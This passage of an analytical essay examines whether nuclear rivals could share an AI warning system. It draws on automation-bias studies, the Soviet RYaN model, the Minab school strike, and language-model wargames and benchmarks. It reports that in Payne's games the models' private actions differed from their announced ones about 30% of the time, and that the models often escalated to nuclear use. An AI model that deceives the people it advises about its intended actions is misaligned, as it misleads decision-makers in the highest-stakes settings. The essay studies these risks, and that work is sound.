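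Differences in method explain some of the disagreement between these findings. The survey experiments recorded what people did when they had a few seconds to decide, while the table-top exercise recorded what specialists said in a long discussion. Someone could sincerely express distrust of algorithms in a discussion and still follow one when tired and short of time.

A machine's record also affects how people use its advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Operators might therefore be less likely to notice a warning system's failure if it had worked for ten years than if its record were mixed.

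Air-defense crews have erred both by relying too much on automated systems and by rejecting correct output. In 2003 American Patriot batteries misidentified friendly aircraft, and Horowitz and Kahn attribute the deaths of three airmen partly to the crews' habit of relying on automated settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output under stress.

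Two rivals might not reach the same stage at the same time. Suppose the shared system correctly reports that an alarm is false. Officers in one capital believe the report and stand down. Officers in the other remember that the system failed in an exercise last year, so they keep their bombers ready. Officers in the first capital then have to wonder why the other side's bombers are on alert when both sides have read the same reassuring report. Horowitz thinks a little undertrust could be a useful safeguard in missile detection. That makes sense when the system reports an attack, but undertrust is dangerous when the system reports that there is none.

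### RYaN and the score of 45

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The programme was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Officers abroad watched for clues such as lights burning late in defence ministries.

A computer model supported the work. According to a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, the model combined about 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors into one score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. KGB analysts considered the Soviet Union safe from attack at 60 or above and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

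The model turned a broad judgement about the balance of power into a number, from which analysts inferred how tempting an attack might look to Washington. The model did not detect missiles. The analysts had chosen the weights themselves, and some of the intelligence they relied on was poor, which no calculation could have corrected. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said his colleagues sent Moscow alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them.

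Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared an attack in 1983, and it is unclear how much weight those leaders gave RYaN's score. RYaN is therefore good evidence that a nuclear power will build its fears into a computer program, but weak evidence that the program made war more likely.

If American officials had seen the score, they might have realised sooner that some people in Moscow felt close to real danger, which sensor data cannot show. But Soviet leaders who knew that Washington was reading the score would have had reasons to change it, to hide their weakness or to look more alarmed than they were.

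### The school in Minab

A conventional strike in 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell what a machine contributed to a mistake. The United States used the Maven Smart System, an AI targeting tool, in the war with Iran that began on 28 February. Kahn and colleagues report that it gave senior commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days. Before the war, an American unit using Maven had performed about as well with twenty people as a targeting cell of more than two thousand did during the invasion of Iraq.

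An American strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

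All of these accounts could be partly true. If an old record still listed the building as a military site, the software could have processed the record correctly and a person could have approved the target, and the missile would still have hit a school. Kahn and colleagues distinguish an operator's automation bias from orders to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. The Pentagon has not published the evidence needed to determine whether either happened in Minab.

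Nine months after the war began, the parties still had not agreed on what went wrong. If a shared system gave a mistaken warning, two hostile governments and perhaps a developer would be having the same argument within minutes.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have also run experiments in which language models replace human decision-makers. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

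A turn went as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation and its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it was going to do.
4. It privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

Both models chose at the same time from 30 options between surrender and all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

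The table shows how many times each model reached each level, out of the 14 times it played a side. The levels are cumulative, so a strategic threat also counts as reaching the tactical level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or above | Threat of strategic strikes or above | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2, both after simulated accidents |

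Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. The models' announcements matched their actions about 70% of the time.

GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games but won 75% of those with a deadline. With a deadline, its typical peak of escalation also rose from nuclear posturing to a level between strategic threats and all-out war. A missile alarm also imposes a deadline, so this is the most worrying result for nuclear warning. But the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

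In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay objects that such abstract games reveal little about how a real crisis would escalate. He gave an AI model military doctrine, historical cases and detailed scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, and ran the scenarios hundreds of times. Nuclear use usually came when one side was about to lose the regional war, and it usually stayed limited. His results are closer to Payne's than the tone of the two pieces suggests, since the models in both sets of simulations did use nuclear weapons but seldom beyond a limited scale. The results differ most clearly in how the wars ended. Stalemates and bargaining were more common than victories in Keay's simulations, while every one of Payne's games had a winner.

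### Asking models for a recommendation

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gives models a role closer to an adviser's. In each of its 151 scenarios, written by two specialists in international relations, a model recommends a course of action for a named state from a fixed list. In half the scenarios, the model recommends how far to escalate a crisis, with five options from no escalation to nuclear use. The others concern arms control, building nuclear weapons and stopping other states from getting them. Changing the state and adding sentences to the text turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, for 380,560 responses.

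The models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of the escalation responses, but they recommended nuclear threats much more often. The combined rate of nuclear use and threats ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Restraint in a crisis did not predict cooperation elsewhere. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, yet it declined arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models.

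The same model often gave different answers to the same question. A model's five runs all agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of these prompts, a model's five answers mixed nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five and two capitals each ask it once, there is a 32% chance (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) that only one of them gets that recommendation. Showing both capitals the output of a single run would remove the disagreement, though the answer would still depend partly on chance. Running the model many times and showing both sides how the answers varied would be more informative.

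The models' advice also depended on which state they were advising. Averaged over all eight models, they chose nuclear options 31% of the time for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues caution that this may not be bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. But if one model advised both the United States and North Korea, and each could read the other's advice, the United States would see the model recommend nuclear options to North Korea about three times as often as to itself.

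Wording had a smaller effect. Adding sentences about the threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the nuclear rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

The fixed list may have left out answers the models would have chosen. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 40 of 136 responses, usually to combine listed options or attach conditions. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether the models are more aggressive than people. However, a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, found models more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

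### From playing a leader to advising both sides

These rates don't measure the chance that a shared system would start a war. Payne's models played to win, and the benchmark prompted models for the best course of action for one state. A shared model would not act for either state and would describe a launch without recommending a response. Its most likely failure would be a misleading description, which neither study measured.

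The instability of the models' output is more likely to carry over to a shared system, because a summary of sensor readings could also change from run to run or with a small change in the prompt. The rivals would have to agree on the instructions as well as the model, since a sentence about national survival might alter the output. Developers have already replaced some of the model versions tested in these studies, and results for one version may not hold for the next.

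The language a model reasons in could also affect its advice. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Touchent, who found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. If a shared model worked in English for Washington and Chinese for Beijing, its developers would have to check that both governments were getting the same assessment.

### Whose idea of deterrence?

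A system that explains events to rivals may use words that they understand differently. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) argues that "deterrence" is one such word. In Western usage, a state deters an attack mainly by threatening to respond to it. The Russian term *sderzhivanie* is closer to "restraining" or "holding back", and covers active military and non-military steps, in peace and war, that stop an opponent from acting. These include keeping the opponent unsure, and Russia's 2024 nuclear policy calls for uncertainty about the scale, time and place of retaliation.

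If Russia moved nuclear-capable missiles towards a border during a conventional war, a Russian officer might call this restraining NATO, while a Western analyst might call it preparation for a nuclear strike. A shared model trained mainly on Western strategic writing might report "preparation for nuclear use" to both capitals, and Moscow would think the model was biased towards the West. If the developers changed the label to "deterrent measure", Washington could complain that the model was biased towards Russia.

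Models may also adopt a state's own account of its policy. A quarter of the responses for China that Jensen and colleagues reviewed by hand mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. A Chinese official would probably consider that essential context, but an American official who doubted the pledge would see it as uncritical repetition of Beijing's claim.

Zatsepina also discusses "reflexive control", a Russian military idea in which one side shapes the information its opponent receives so that the opponent chooses, by its own reasoning, what the first side wants. A shared data feed would be a convenient way to do this. American officers who knew the theory might suspect the feed even when Russia was not manipulating it.

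Zatsepina bases her argument on doctrine, official statements and other scholars' work, and she makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in its nuclear forces. The contrast is also easy to exaggerate, because Western governments use alerts and deliberate ambiguity too, and Schelling, an American, wrote about winning a confrontation by raising the risk of war on purpose. But experts do misread each other's doctrine even without AI. Zatsepina cites the analysts Kofman and Fink, who found no basis in Russian doctrine for a common Western belief that Moscow planned to exploit an American shortage of low-yield nuclear weapons.

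The safest course would be to limit a shared model to reporting physical facts, such as "four objects, launched at 02:10, heading north-east". That would avoid most arguments about meaning but lose much of what AI might add to a radar display, including any judgement about whether the launch was a test.

### The missing experiment

These studies suggest that two rivals might react differently to the same report. Reliance on AI varied with people's knowledge of it, and the cadets, unlike the civilians, paid attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. If experienced officers do too, rivals might build more trust by testing a system together than by explaining how it works. Officers would probably reject some correct reassurances and accept some false alarms, but nobody yet knows how often, or whether sharing a system would make either mistake more common.

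The main gap in the evidence is how each side's beliefs about the other would affect its decisions, because in every experiment described here, people judged a machine's advice without a rival reading it too. During a false alarm, a government with a shared system would ask whether the report was right, whether the rival believed it, and whether the rival expected to be believed. Knowing that both sides had the same report might calm them, but it might also alarm them if one side then failed to stand down.

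An experiment could test this directly. Pairs of teams would play opposing governments during a missile alarm. In one condition, each team would have its own private warning system. In another, both would see the same report and know that the other side could see it. In a third, both would see the same report without knowing that the other side had it, which would separate the effect of better information from the effect of sharing it openly. The report would sometimes be wrong. Researchers would record each team's estimate of the chance of an attack, what it thought the other team believed, and whether it raised its alert level or launched.

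The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that 30% of pairs raised their alert level during a false alarm when they had private systems, and that open sharing reduced this to 20%. Researchers would need about 290 pairs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With teams of five, the first two conditions alone would take about 5,800 people, ten times as many as played in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. Using individuals instead of teams would cut this to about 1,160 but leave out the discussion among advisers that shapes real decisions.

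Language models could play thousands of trial games cheaply and help researchers find flaws in the design. They could not replace the human players, because the games are meant to test how far officers from rival countries would trust the machine and each other. Serving officers from two nuclear rivals would be the best participants, but they would also be the hardest to recruit, so a first version could use retired officers. Neither government would have to share real warning data for it.
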